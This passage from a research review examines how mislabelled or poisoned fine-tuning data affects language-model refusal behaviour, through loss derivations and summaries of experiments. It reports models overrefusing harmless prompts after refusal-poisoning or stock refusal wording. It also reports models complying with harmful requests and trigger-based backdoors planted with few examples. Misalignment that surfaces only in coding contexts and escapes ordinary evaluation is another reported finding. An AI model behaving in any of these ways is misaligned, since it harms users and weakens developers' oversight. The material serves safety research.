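The first part of the cross-entropy loss is the randomness of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data's distribution and the model's and is zero only when they are identical. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) accordingly describes the purpose of cross-entropy training as learning the true conditional distribution of the data. That distribution includes any errors in the data.

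Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a harmful prompt, and refuses with probability p. If a share r of the examples about such prompts comply, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -(1-r)\log p - r\log(1-p)$$

and its minimum is at p = 1 − r. With r = 0.03, the loss is 0.135 for a model that refuses 97% of the time and 0.208 for one that refuses 99.9% of the time. Training would therefore make the safer model less safe. The relevant r is the local noise rate for harmful prompts, so 12 wrong answers among 400 such prompts are enough for 3%.

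A model that complies 3% of the time will usually pass a brief test. Over 100 independent samples, however, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

and 23 samples already make it more likely than not. An evaluator who always takes the model's likelier response would see a refusal every time and measure no harmful compliance at all. Developers can also lower the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens likelier still. If the whole decision rests on one token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which reduces 3% to about 0.1%. The chance of a harmful answer in 100 samples is then about 9%, so a lower temperature reduces the problem without removing it.

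The 95% figure assumes that every harmful prompt has the same 3% chance of an answer. A model could instead always answer 3% of the prompts and never answer the others. With one sample per prompt, a benchmark would report about 3% for both models. But someone who chose a harmful prompt at random and tried it 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from the first model and a 3% chance from the second. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only by sampling each prompt repeatedly.

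The prediction also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Fine-tuning is short, so a real model may stop far from that minimum. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives a bound showing that, in the worst case, even a low cross-entropy gives little control over what a model generates. Experiments need to check whether 3% in the data leads to 3% in the output.

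Preference pairs lead to a different prediction. Suppose that DPO compares the same refusal and the same harmful answer in many pairs, and that a share r of these pairs have reversed labels. The loss has its minimum where the logistic term for the correct order equals 1 − r. Rearranging the DPO formula gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{refuse})}{\pi_\theta(\text{comply})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

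With r = 0.03 and β = 0.1, the last factor is about 10¹⁵. No training run gets near such odds, but the formula shows that DPO does not tend toward 3% compliance. It amplifies whichever decision is preferred in most of the pairs, so the danger for DPO is in topics where most of the labels are wrong.

### The pull of one wrong example

The loss also determines how strongly each example affects the model during training. Let s be the model's score for refusing and p = σ(s) its probability of refusing, where σ is again the logistic function. The slope of the loss with respect to s is p − 1 for a refusal example and p for a compliance example, so training raises s in proportion to 1 − p on a refusal example and lowers it in proportion to p on a compliance example. This is the two-label case of a general formula in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian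 and colleagues, 2020), in which an example's effect on the model is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label.

| Probability of refusal, p | Push of one refusal | Pull of one harmful answer | Refusals needed to offset one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

At p = 0.98, one wrong example offsets 49 right ones. The imbalance arises because the right examples have almost stopped acting: the model already does what they teach. The two forces balance when

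$$(1-r)(1-p) = r\,p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p = 1-r$$

which is the minimum found above. One wrong example among 50 therefore holds the refusal rate at 98%. It does not cancel what the other 49 have taught, and the ratio of 49 to 1 is easy to misread as evidence that a few bad examples ruin a model.

The imbalance does matter for a model that already refuses well. If the model starts at p = 0.98, training on data with 1% wrong answers still raises its refusal rate towards 99%, but training on data with 5% wrong answers lowers it towards 95%. Individual training steps vary more. In a batch of 32 harmful prompts with one wrong answer, the 31 refusals push the refusal rate up with a combined force of 0.62, while the wrong answer pushes it down with a force of 0.98, so that step makes the model less likely to refuse.

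This derivation assumes that all prompts share one score, but real models have no such score. Only measurements inside a real model can show how much one example affects other prompts.

### When the errors share a topic

Symmetric noise leaves the best decision unchanged only because the errors fall at random. Angluin and Laird gave an example in which the error rate depends on the kind of instance. Rare instances make up 10% of the data and are mislabelled 60% of the time, while common instances are mislabelled 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%, which is below one half. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that is wrong about every rare instance and right about every common one disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose the wrong rule.

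Far fewer errors have the same effect if they are concentrated on similar prompts. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 examples of harmful prompts, all of which should be refused, but 30 of the responses comply. The noise rate among harmful prompts is 1%. If the errors fell at random, a topic with 40 examples would contain 0.4 of them on average. But if all 30 fell within that topic, perhaps because one annotator misread the policy on it, the topic would have 30 compliant responses and 10 refusals. A rule that complies on this topic and refuses elsewhere would then match all but 10 of the 3,000 examples, while a rule that refuses everything would match all but 30.

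A model that matched the proportions in its training data would comply with 75% of requests on that topic and with none on the others. If the test prompts had the same mix of topics as the data, its average harmful compliance would be 40/3,000 × 75%, or 1%. A model trained on the same number of errors spread evenly across topics would have the same average, but it would comply with only 1% of requests on the affected topic.

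Preference training would make the contrast sharper. If 30 of 40 pairs have reversed labels and β is 0.1, the formula above divides the odds of refusal by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the reference model refused 50 times for every answer, the trained model would comply more than 99.9% of the time at the minimum of the loss.

This damage is limited because reversing the majority in a topic takes wrong labels on slightly more than half of its examples. Here, 21 errors would have been enough, or 0.7% of the harmful prompts. Diochnos shows that, in general, an attacker who chooses which labels to change must change slightly more than ε/2 of them to make the learner wrong on a share ε of inputs. Wrong labels on 1% of the data can therefore reverse the decision on at most just under 2% of it. The theory supports the claim that a very small amount of bad data is enough to spoil one topic, but it gives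 no reason to expect the same amount to reverse a model's behaviour everywhere, unless the model generalises from one topic to others.

Such an attacker is dangerous because it can choose which examples to corrupt. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can access only randomly chosen examples and decides whether to change each one's label. A learner that minimises disagreements needs no more data against this adversary than against ordinary symmetric noise, because every label the adversary leaves unchanged supports the correct rule.

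Attackers who can write the prompts as well are far harder to resist. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below ε if an adversary can replace a random share of the examples with anything and that share is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Diochnos proves a simplified form of the theorem. Suppose that privacy requests are 5% of all prompts and the attacker replaces 4.8% of the examples with wrongly answered privacy requests. Correctly answered privacy requests in the remaining 95.2% also make up 4.8% of the total, so the data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers and no evidence of which are right. By contrast, symmetric noise is tolerable at any rate below 50%.

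### Early learning and memorization

So far the argument has assumed that examples about similar prompts average out, but a neural network with enough capacity can learn each example separately, including the errors. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated this by replacing the true labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels easily, while their error on new images was no better than chance. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), this was surprising because it contradicts a classical explanation for why the same networks do well on new images after training on real labels. That explanation is that the networks can in effect represent only simple rules, but networks with that limit could not have fitted random labels.

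Neural networks take time to memorize wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first, the network predicted the true category for many of the mislabeled images. With further training, it memorized their wrong labels.

They proved that the same sequence occurs in a simple linear classifier that separates two clusters of points. At the start, every example has about the same influence on training, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the updates. As the classifier learns, the correctly labelled examples lose influence and the mislabelled ones gain it, as in the two-outcome model above. When the data have many dimensions, the classifier can fit each wrong label individually, and it eventually memorizes all of them.

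For safety fine-tuning, this suggests that errors do more harm with more passes through the data, and that stopping early offers some protection. But that protection depends on two conditions that refusal data may not meet. One is that most of the examples are correct, because the model first learns the response that most examples share. In the topic with 30 answers and 10 refusals, most examples comply, so the model would learn the error first and might memorize the refusals later as exceptions.

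Liu and colleagues' proof also relies on an initial phase in which correctly labeled and mislabeled examples contribute similarly to the gradient. Fine-tuning a model that already refuses 98% of harmful prompts starts in the later phase, where mislabeled examples contribute nearly all of the gradient. The early protection against learning the wrong labels would then be brief or absent. This prediction follows from the formula for the gradient, and only an experiment on a model with prior safety training can confirm it.

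Memorization also has an uncertain effect on new prompts. A model that has memorized harmful answers to 30 prompts will repeat them when given those prompts, but it may either refuse all other harmful prompts or comply with close paraphrases. Theory can't be used to predict which will happen, because that depends on which prompts the model treats as similar.

### Heavy noise in image classifiers

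The strongest evidence that wrong labels do little harm comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one was still over 90% accurate on clean test images. Accuracy was over 85% on CIFAR-10 with 10 random labels per correct one, and over 70% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with five. The ImageNet figure counts a prediction as right if the true category was among the network's top five guesses.

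These results agree with the theory. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels are right and each wrong digit gets about 10. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while the slight excess of correct ones adds up. Performance dropped when they made one wrong digit as common as the right one.

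The amount of data needed also fits the theory. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1. With the random labels included, the training sets had 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. With two labels, the same dilution would make 1 − 2r equal to 1/11 and 1/51, so the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule predicts a 21.5-fold increase. MNIST has ten labels, so the close match may be partly luck.

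Refusal data violate most of the assumptions behind these experiments. In Rolnick and colleagues' data, the chance of an error could depend on the correct category but not on the individual image, and they warn that their findings do not cover adversarial noise. Refusal errors depend on the content of the prompt. Random labels on MNIST are spread over ten digits, so the correct label can be the most common with only 11% of the total. When there are only two possible decisions, all errors favor the same wrong one, so the correct decision needs more than half of the labels.

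Safety sets such as Bianchi and colleagues' are also small, and a single topic may have only a few dozen demonstrations, whereas Rolnick and colleagues needed thousands of correct labels for ten digits. They found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. They scored only the network's top choices, and such a score would not show how often a model complies with harmful requests when sampled. A model that refused 90% of those requests would fail most safety standards.

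Errors are also harder to identify in small topics, a problem George and colleagues describe for data of any kind. When many examples agree, an odd one out is almost certainly an error, but when there are only a few and they disagree, it could equally be a rare but correct exception. Refusal policies have many such exceptions, like the question about how to kill a Python process. If a dataset contains three refusals of requests about killing and one answer, those four examples are not enough for a model to determine whether the answer is a mistake or the first example of a legitimate category.

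## Experiments that add harmful answers to training data

A few hundred harmful answers among several thousand training examples can make a model comply with most harmful requests. In nearly all the experiments behind this finding, researchers mixed the harmful answers with harmless material and included no refusals. The overall noise rate was often 10% or less, but the rate among harmful prompts was 100%, because every harmful prompt was paired with a harmful answer. Only a few experiments kept correct refusals in the data, as a developer doing safety fine-tuning would.

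### Harmful answers without refusals

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already refused most harmful requests, to sort news articles by topic. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 250 or 500 were answers to harmful requests and the rest were news articles. After three epochs, a judge model labelled the replies to several sets of harmful prompts. On HarmBench, one of these sets, the model complied with 8% of requests after training on news alone, 93% with 250 harmful answers and 95% with 500. Accuracy on the news task stayed between 89.9% and 91.2%, so a developer who tested only that task would not have noticed the increase in harmful compliance.

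*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) found a more gradual decline when it trained Meta's Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, a mix of mathematics problems and harmful answers. The table compares its harmful scores with those of Wang and colleagues on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts.

| Study | Training examples | Harmful answers | Overall noise rate | Local noise rate | Harmful score (0–100) |
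|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | no harmful prompts | 2.2 |
| | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 16.2 |
| | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100% | 57.3 |
| | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 71.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | no harmful prompts | 1.3 |
| | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 100% | 73.2 |
| | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 100% | 83.7 |

The local rate was 100% in every run with harmful answers, yet the scores range from 16 to 84. A model that fully minimized the loss on such data would never refuse, but fine-tuning usually stops well before the minimum. The score therefore also depends on how many harmful answers the model was trained on and how much each one changed it.

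All of these models had earlier safety training, and the noise rates exclude the refusals in the data from that training. The experiments therefore measure how quickly harmful answers undo refusal, not how well a model learns to refuse from data that contain errors.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested much lower doses on 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. The rest were passages from books, cut in two so that the model learned to continue the first half. The overall noise rate was therefore between 0% and 2%, and the local rate was 100% in every training set with harmful answers.

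Bowen and colleagues then gave each model 50 harmful requests and scored its replies from 0 to 1. A reply scored highly if it didn't refuse and was also specific and convincing. They took the change in a model's score since before fine-tuning and fitted

$$\text{change in score} = \alpha_{\text{series}} + \gamma_{\text{dose}} + \beta \log N$$

where N is the number of parameters. The α term allows for differences between model series, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and the γ term for differences between doses. After five epochs, β was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale.

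Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may be the whole explanation. Bowen and colleagues also consider whether safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They suggest testing whether larger models learn harmless new behaviours faster too, since that result would support the first explanation.

Two features of the measurement could exaggerate the trend. Specific and convincing answers score higher, so a large model could outscore a small one even if both complied equally often. The change in score is also measured from the model before fine-tuning, so it includes any effect of the book passages. They may have had some effect, since OpenAI's automated safety checks blocked GPT-4o mini after Bowen and colleagues trained it on the book passages alone, although those checks gave inconsistent results in other runs.

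Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions were less affected than its smaller ones (estimated β of −0.063, with a 96% probability that the true value is negative). The smallest version, at two billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversed trend may reflect a weak small model more than robust large ones. The overall positive trend is stronger when Gemma 2 is excluded.

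The effect of model size did not clearly weaken at lower doses of harmful answers. After one epoch, size mattered less at lower doses, but this difference disappeared with further training. The lowest non-zero dose was 25 harmful answers, or 0.5% of the training data, and Bowen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the analysis below that level.

### The number of harmful answers and their share

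The table above suggests that the number of harmful answers matters more than their share of the training data. When harmful answers made up 10% of the data, the score was 16 with 100 harmful answers and 84 with 500. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, harmful examples and tests.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Most examples were harmless instructions with answers. Each set also included harmful requests that carried a deliberate mark and were answered, and an equal number that had no mark and were refused. They wanted the model to comply with harmful requests only when the mark was present.

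With the number of marked answers fixed, a hundredfold increase in the size of the training set made little difference. According to a curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results, 30 marked answers lead to compliance with about 80% of marked requests in a set of 1,000 examples and about 76% in a set of 100,000, even though the overall noise rate falls from 3% to 0.03%. The same pattern held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, although it needed more marked examples. It also held in pre-training, where 250 documents were enough to plant a different behaviour, producing gibberish, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

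The local noise rate, however, never changed. Half of the harmful requests in every fine-tuning set had answers and half had refusals, so the local rate was 50% for harmful requests as a whole, 100% for marked ones and 0% for unmarked ones. Adding harmless instructions lowered only the overall rate. The experiment is thus strong evidence that the overall rate is a poor guide to damage, but it cannot show whether the number of bad examples would still matter more than their share if there were many more refusals of the same kind of request.

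The mark also limited the damage to marked requests. In a run with 100 marked answers, 100 refusals and 800 harmless examples, the model complied with 96% of marked requests and refused all the unmarked ones. Random errors have no such mark, so a wrongly answered request looks much like the correctly refused ones, and those refusals should counteract it. Errors that share a topic are more like the marked answers, because the model can use the topic to tell them apart from the rest.

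The required number of bad examples also depends on how the model is trained. Souly and colleagues needed more of them when they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a related experiment, the mark made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, and the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. The order of the data mattered too. When all the marked answers came at the start, long training on harmless examples afterwards almost eliminated their effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates from bad examples. This would explain why the number matters so much in a single pass through the data, when each example contributes to only one update.

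Harmless examples also don't reliably offset harmful ones when both appear in a prompt instead of in training data. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that harmless examples reduced harmful compliance in two of four models, made no significant difference in one and increased it slightly in the fourth.

### Harmful answers alongside refusals

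Correct refusals directly train the behaviour that harmful answers damage, so they should protect a model better than harmless text does. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues added 500 safe examples from PKU-SafeRLHF to a set of 4,500 news articles and 500 harmful answers. The overall noise rate fell only from 10% to 9.1%, but if all the added examples were refusals, the local rate fell from 100% to 50%.

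After training on this mixture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 15.7% of the requests in StrongREJECT (up from 0.3% before fine-tuning), 46% of those in a third set, JailbreakBench (up from 3%), and 84.5% of those in HarmBench (up from 9.5%). Wang and colleagues give no figures for the same mixture without the safe examples. The nearest match is the same model trained on mathematics problems with 10% harmful answers, which complied with 81.5% of requests in StrongREJECT, 51% in JailbreakBench and 87% in HarmBench. The safe examples therefore seem to have reduced compliance a great deal on StrongREJECT and very little on the other two. The 46% on JailbreakBench is high for that set, where no model in the paper exceeds 57.5%.

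Label-noise theory predicts about 50% compliance at a local rate of 50%, but only the JailbreakBench result is perhaps near that figure. One possible reason is that the harmful answers and the safe examples came from different collections. If the collections differ in wording or subject, the model can learn to answer one kind of request and refuse the other, much as Souly and colleagues' model did with marked and unmarked requests. In that case, HarmBench may resemble the requests that were answered in the training data, and StrongREJECT those that were refused. Testing this would require both refusals and harmful answers to requests from the same collection.

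Safe examples that contain errors may do harm. *DataRx* (2026) added safe examples to training data made up of mathematics problems. The trained models became less safe as the share of "safe" examples from BeaverTails increased, whereas a small number of examples from another dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced harmful compliance. *DataRx* attributes the difference to noisy examples in BeaverTails. The error rate among the examples it used is unknown, but the two audits described earlier changed 7% and 15% of all BeaverTails labels. Based on the balance between right and wrong examples, errors at that level could lower the refusal rate of a model that already refuses 98% of harmful requests. But the two datasets surely differ in more than their error rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

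### Wrong advice instead of harmful answers

Experiments that use wrong answers to ordinary questions have varied the share of bad data most widely. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples in each set were correct. Each set covered a single field and the errors were a random sample, so the error rate within the field equalled the overall error rate. An LLM judge then graded the model's replies to 100 questions from that field.

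The paper contradicts itself about the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data. According to the abstract, this much dramatically degrades performance in the field but not moral alignment. The results section calls the effect on both insignificant, and the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both at only 10%. The paper's tables support the results section. For sets with obvious errors, they give these numbers of poor or dangerous replies to the 100 questions:

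| Wrong examples (overall and local) | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The number of excellent replies about finance did fall at low doses. The original GPT-4o gave 89, but after training it gave only 16 with 10% wrong examples, 14 with 25% and 17 with 50%. The drop hardly depended on the share of wrong examples, so it probably came from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the model copied the style of the training answers. Ouyang and colleagues never trained a model on entirely correct examples, which would have shown whether fine-tuning alone caused the drop.

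Label-noise theory predicts roughly this sharp rise above 50% for a model that always gives its most likely reply. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, which makes a model do this, so the low figures for 10% and 25% may understate how often users would get bad advice at an ordinary temperature.

Some of the models also gave harmful replies to questions outside their field, a result known as emergent misalignment. When 90% of the training examples contained subtle errors, the rate of such replies was 38.9% for finance and 46.5% for law. It was zero in both fields when at least half of the examples were correct, and zero for code whatever the share of incorrect examples. For health, the published table repeats the finance figures.

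These results concern wrong advice, not refusals. GPT-4o already knew the right answers to most of the questions, which may have protected it from a minority of wrong answers in the training data, and a model's decision to refuse may be easier or harder to change than its answers. The conclusion's emphasis on extremely clean data also warrants some caution because Ouyang and Jin work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services company with a commercial interest in that conclusion.

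Other experiments found different thresholds for emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also used sets of 6,000 examples. Subtly incorrect health advice was enough to cause emergent misalignment at 25% of the set, while insecure code caused only mild misalignment at 75%. The overall and local rates were again equal.

Adding harmless data of another kind can hide the misalignment caused by harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The local noise rate for coding was 100%, and the overall rate varied with the mixture. When the model's instructions set up a coding context, its average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code. An evaluator who asks questions only in an ordinary conversation can miss this misalignment. Results also varied widely between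 questions, and on some of them misalignment fell as the share of insecure code increased.

### Flipped labels inside the safety data

The most direct test of inconsistent refusal data would replace a random share of correct refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, then measure harmful compliance at each proportion. Such experiments are very scarce, and none of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here ran one. Bowen and colleagues left out flipped labels because they considered them mainly a problem for classifiers, although refusing or complying is also a choice between two classes.

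The closest published experiments flip the labels on preference pairs, usually in data about general helpfulness. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a model trained with DPO on randomly flipped labels with one trained on the original labels. The first model's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the pairs flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean the flips did no harm. Because the flips were random, the share of flipped labels in any part of the data should have been close to the overall share. The formula for many copies of the same pair predicts little damage at these levels, since most labels still favor the better response. Real datasets contain few exact copies, so there may be no correct labels for the same pair to offset a wrong one.

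Flips that depend on an example's content may be worse than random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) selected pairs to flip by their features, so some kinds of pair were flipped more often than others. For a small model trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO, the win rate fell from 65.1% with no flips to 30.0% when 10% of all pairs were flipped. It then stayed between 22% and 28% as the overall flip rate rose to 40%. These results can't be compared directly with those for random flips because the models and methods differ, but the direction agrees with the theory. Neither experiment measured harmful compliance.

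*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) did work with safety labels, but it removed errors instead of adding them. It used a judge model to find pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF whose chosen response was clearly less safe than the rejected one. Removing these few pairs made the trained model significantly safer under otherwise identical training, but did not necessarily improve the balance between safety and helpfulness. Kumar and colleagues' audit implies that about 0.3% of pairs in that dataset are fully reversed, though the rate could be higher in parts of it. The result suggests that even rare errors can matter in preference training, although it comes from one dataset and depends on how the judge model rated safety.

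The missing experiment could use the design of *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which starts with 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The paper swaps in the harmful answers for between 1% and 99% of the questions, which changes the overall and local rates together. Each larger set of harmful answers contains all the smaller sets, so the sets do not differ by chance in which questions were chosen. The paper also repeats runs with another random seed to show how much results vary by chance.

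The same approach could separate the effect of the number of harmful answers from the effect of their local rate, meaning their share among answers to similar requests. Bowen and colleagues' highest dose was 100 harmful answers mixed with 4,900 book passages, an overall rate of 2% and a local rate of 100%. Replacing the book passages with 4,900 refusals of similar requests would keep the number and the overall rate the same but lower the local rate to 2%. If the damage depends on the number of harmful answers, both sets should do similar damage. If it depends on the local rate, a model trained on the second set should comply with only about 2% of harmful requests.

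## Experiments on wrongful refusals and refusal wording

Wrong labels can cause over-refusal, but correctly labeled data can also cause a great deal of it. In one experiment, a model's compliance with harmless prompts ranged from 39% to 80% when only the wording of the refusals changed. The harmless examples that accompany the refusals also affect over-refusal. None of the experiments described here varies all three factors together, so the share of over-refusal due to each is still unknown.

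### Harmless prompts paired with refusals

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) paired harmless prompts with refusals to show how an attacker could make a model avoid a subject. Their training sets had 10,000 examples. Most were general instructions with answers, 300 were safety demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, and up to 1,200 were refusals of harmless prompts about one group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of a political party.

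With 1,200 wrongful refusals (12% of the data), Llama2-7B refused 90.5% of new harmless prompts about the chosen group, averaged over four groups, but only about 2% of prompts on other subjects. With 200 (2% of the data), it still refused 68% of prompts about the group. The overall noise rate was low, but the rate among examples about the group was presumably close to 100%, because few of the general instructions would concern that group. The damage stayed within the topic, as label-noise theory predicts for clustered errors, so a general test of over-refusal would barely detect it.

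Accidental errors would probably have a smaller effect. Al Mamun and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, while most of the fine-tuning runs described so far lasted between one and five. Their training data also included answers to similar questions about other groups, so only the group reliably predicted a refusal, a pattern that careless annotators rarely produce.

Other wrongful refusals are scattered over many subjects. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) starts from 52,000 instructions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 and replaces between 1% and 10% of the answers with refusals. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote these refusals, giving a reason for each. The replaced answers were chosen at random, so refusals were about equally common on every subject. After three epochs of training on this data, small models from Meta's OPT series also refused harmless questions from a separate, human-written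 set.

That result is slightly surprising, because the models always produced their most likely next token. If a reply were a single choice between refusing and answering, a scattered minority of errors would have no effect. But a language model generates one token at a time, and refusals tend to start with the same words, while answers start in many different ways. Suppose a model gives "I'm sorry" a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among 20 different openings, so that each has a probability of 4.5%. The model then produces "I'm sorry", even though answers have a total probability of 90%. This may not be what happened in the OPT models, but it is one way the wording of refusals could make a small error rate worse.

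A check on writing quality would not catch these errors. Their average perplexity was 3.68, compared with 3.90 for the original answers, and lower perplexity means that a language model can predict the text more easily. But neither experiment put the errors on borderline prompts, where annotators are most likely to mistake a harmless request for a harmful one.

### The wording of correct refusals

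In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim kept the labels fixed and changed only the text of the refusals. They took four models with no earlier safety training and trained them on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. About 89% of the refusals in that collection open with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that" and then give reasons. Kim and Kim used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to move the stock sentence, remove it, or remove the reasons.

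They also rewrote the reasons in two ways. For a request about making counterfeit money, one version begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and the other "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The table gives compliance rates for two of the models. The harmful prompts come from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct test sets, in that order.

| Training response to harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless XSTest prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts | Mistral-7B, harmless XSTest prompts | Mistral-7B, harmful prompts |
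|---|---|---|---|---|
| stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
| reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2%, 4% | 60% | 3%, 2% |
| reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 3%, 2% | 69% | 4%, 3% |
| reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on stock refusals with reasons apologised and warned about harm and damage, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Both models declined to explain how to blow up a house.

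The safer models were also less useful, but the differences in safety were mostly small. Without the stock sentence, harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Some of this rise depends on the judge. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 labelled the same kinds of reply, the figures without the stock sentence were 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. On four harder sets of harmful prompts, some of them written to get round a model's training, average harmful compliance was about the same with and without the stock sentence (21% and 20% for Llama, 16% and 15% for Mistral). The gap was larger in a repeat with 512 safety demonstrations, where Mistral complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on reasons only and 3% after training on reasons plus the stock sentence.

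The judge may exaggerate the gain on harmless prompts. Kim and Kim told it to count any reply with an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the requested information followed. A model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" can fail the test while answering the question. In one example, a model apologises for having no body and then offers tips on shooting a football. A looser judge raised the measured compliance of the Llama model trained on reasons only from 71% to 81% on XSTest. Kim and Kim report no such figure for the model trained on stock refusals, whose score would probably rise more.

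Length does not explain the gap. The reasons averaged 361 characters and the stock sentences 89, so Kim and Kim cut each set of reasons to its first sentence, reducing the average to 98. Llama then complied with 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, slightly more than with the full reasons. The pattern also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A fixed opening causes much of the drop in compliance even if it refuses nothing. When every set of reasons began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% for stock refusals. This is plausibly because the opening appears only in the safety demonstrations, so once an alarming word has made the model write it, the model has learned to continue only with a cautious reply. Adding stock refusals to the reasons also made the model's first token more predictable. On harmless XSTest prompts,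 the entropy of that token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, was 0.25 after training on stock refusals with reasons and 0.84 after training on reasons only.

### Mixed refusal styles

If a fixed opening is harmful, a dataset whose refusals vary in style might cause less over-refusal than a uniform one. Kim and Kim tested this by replacing the stock sentences with 15 others, some formal, some brief and some sympathetic, while keeping the reasons given for refusing.

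| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts answered: usual stock sentences | 15 varied sentences | No refusal sentence | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered: usual stock sentences | 15 varied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 55% | 71% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 63% | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 44% | 68% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 65% | 2% | 4% |

Mixing refusal styles reduced over-refusal in three of the four models and made no difference in Gemma. But it also increased harmful compliance in three of the four, most of all in Mistral, whose rate on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 9%. Since mixed styles didn't make any model refuse harmless prompts more often, an auditor who counts differences in style as inconsistency should not treat them like wrong labels.

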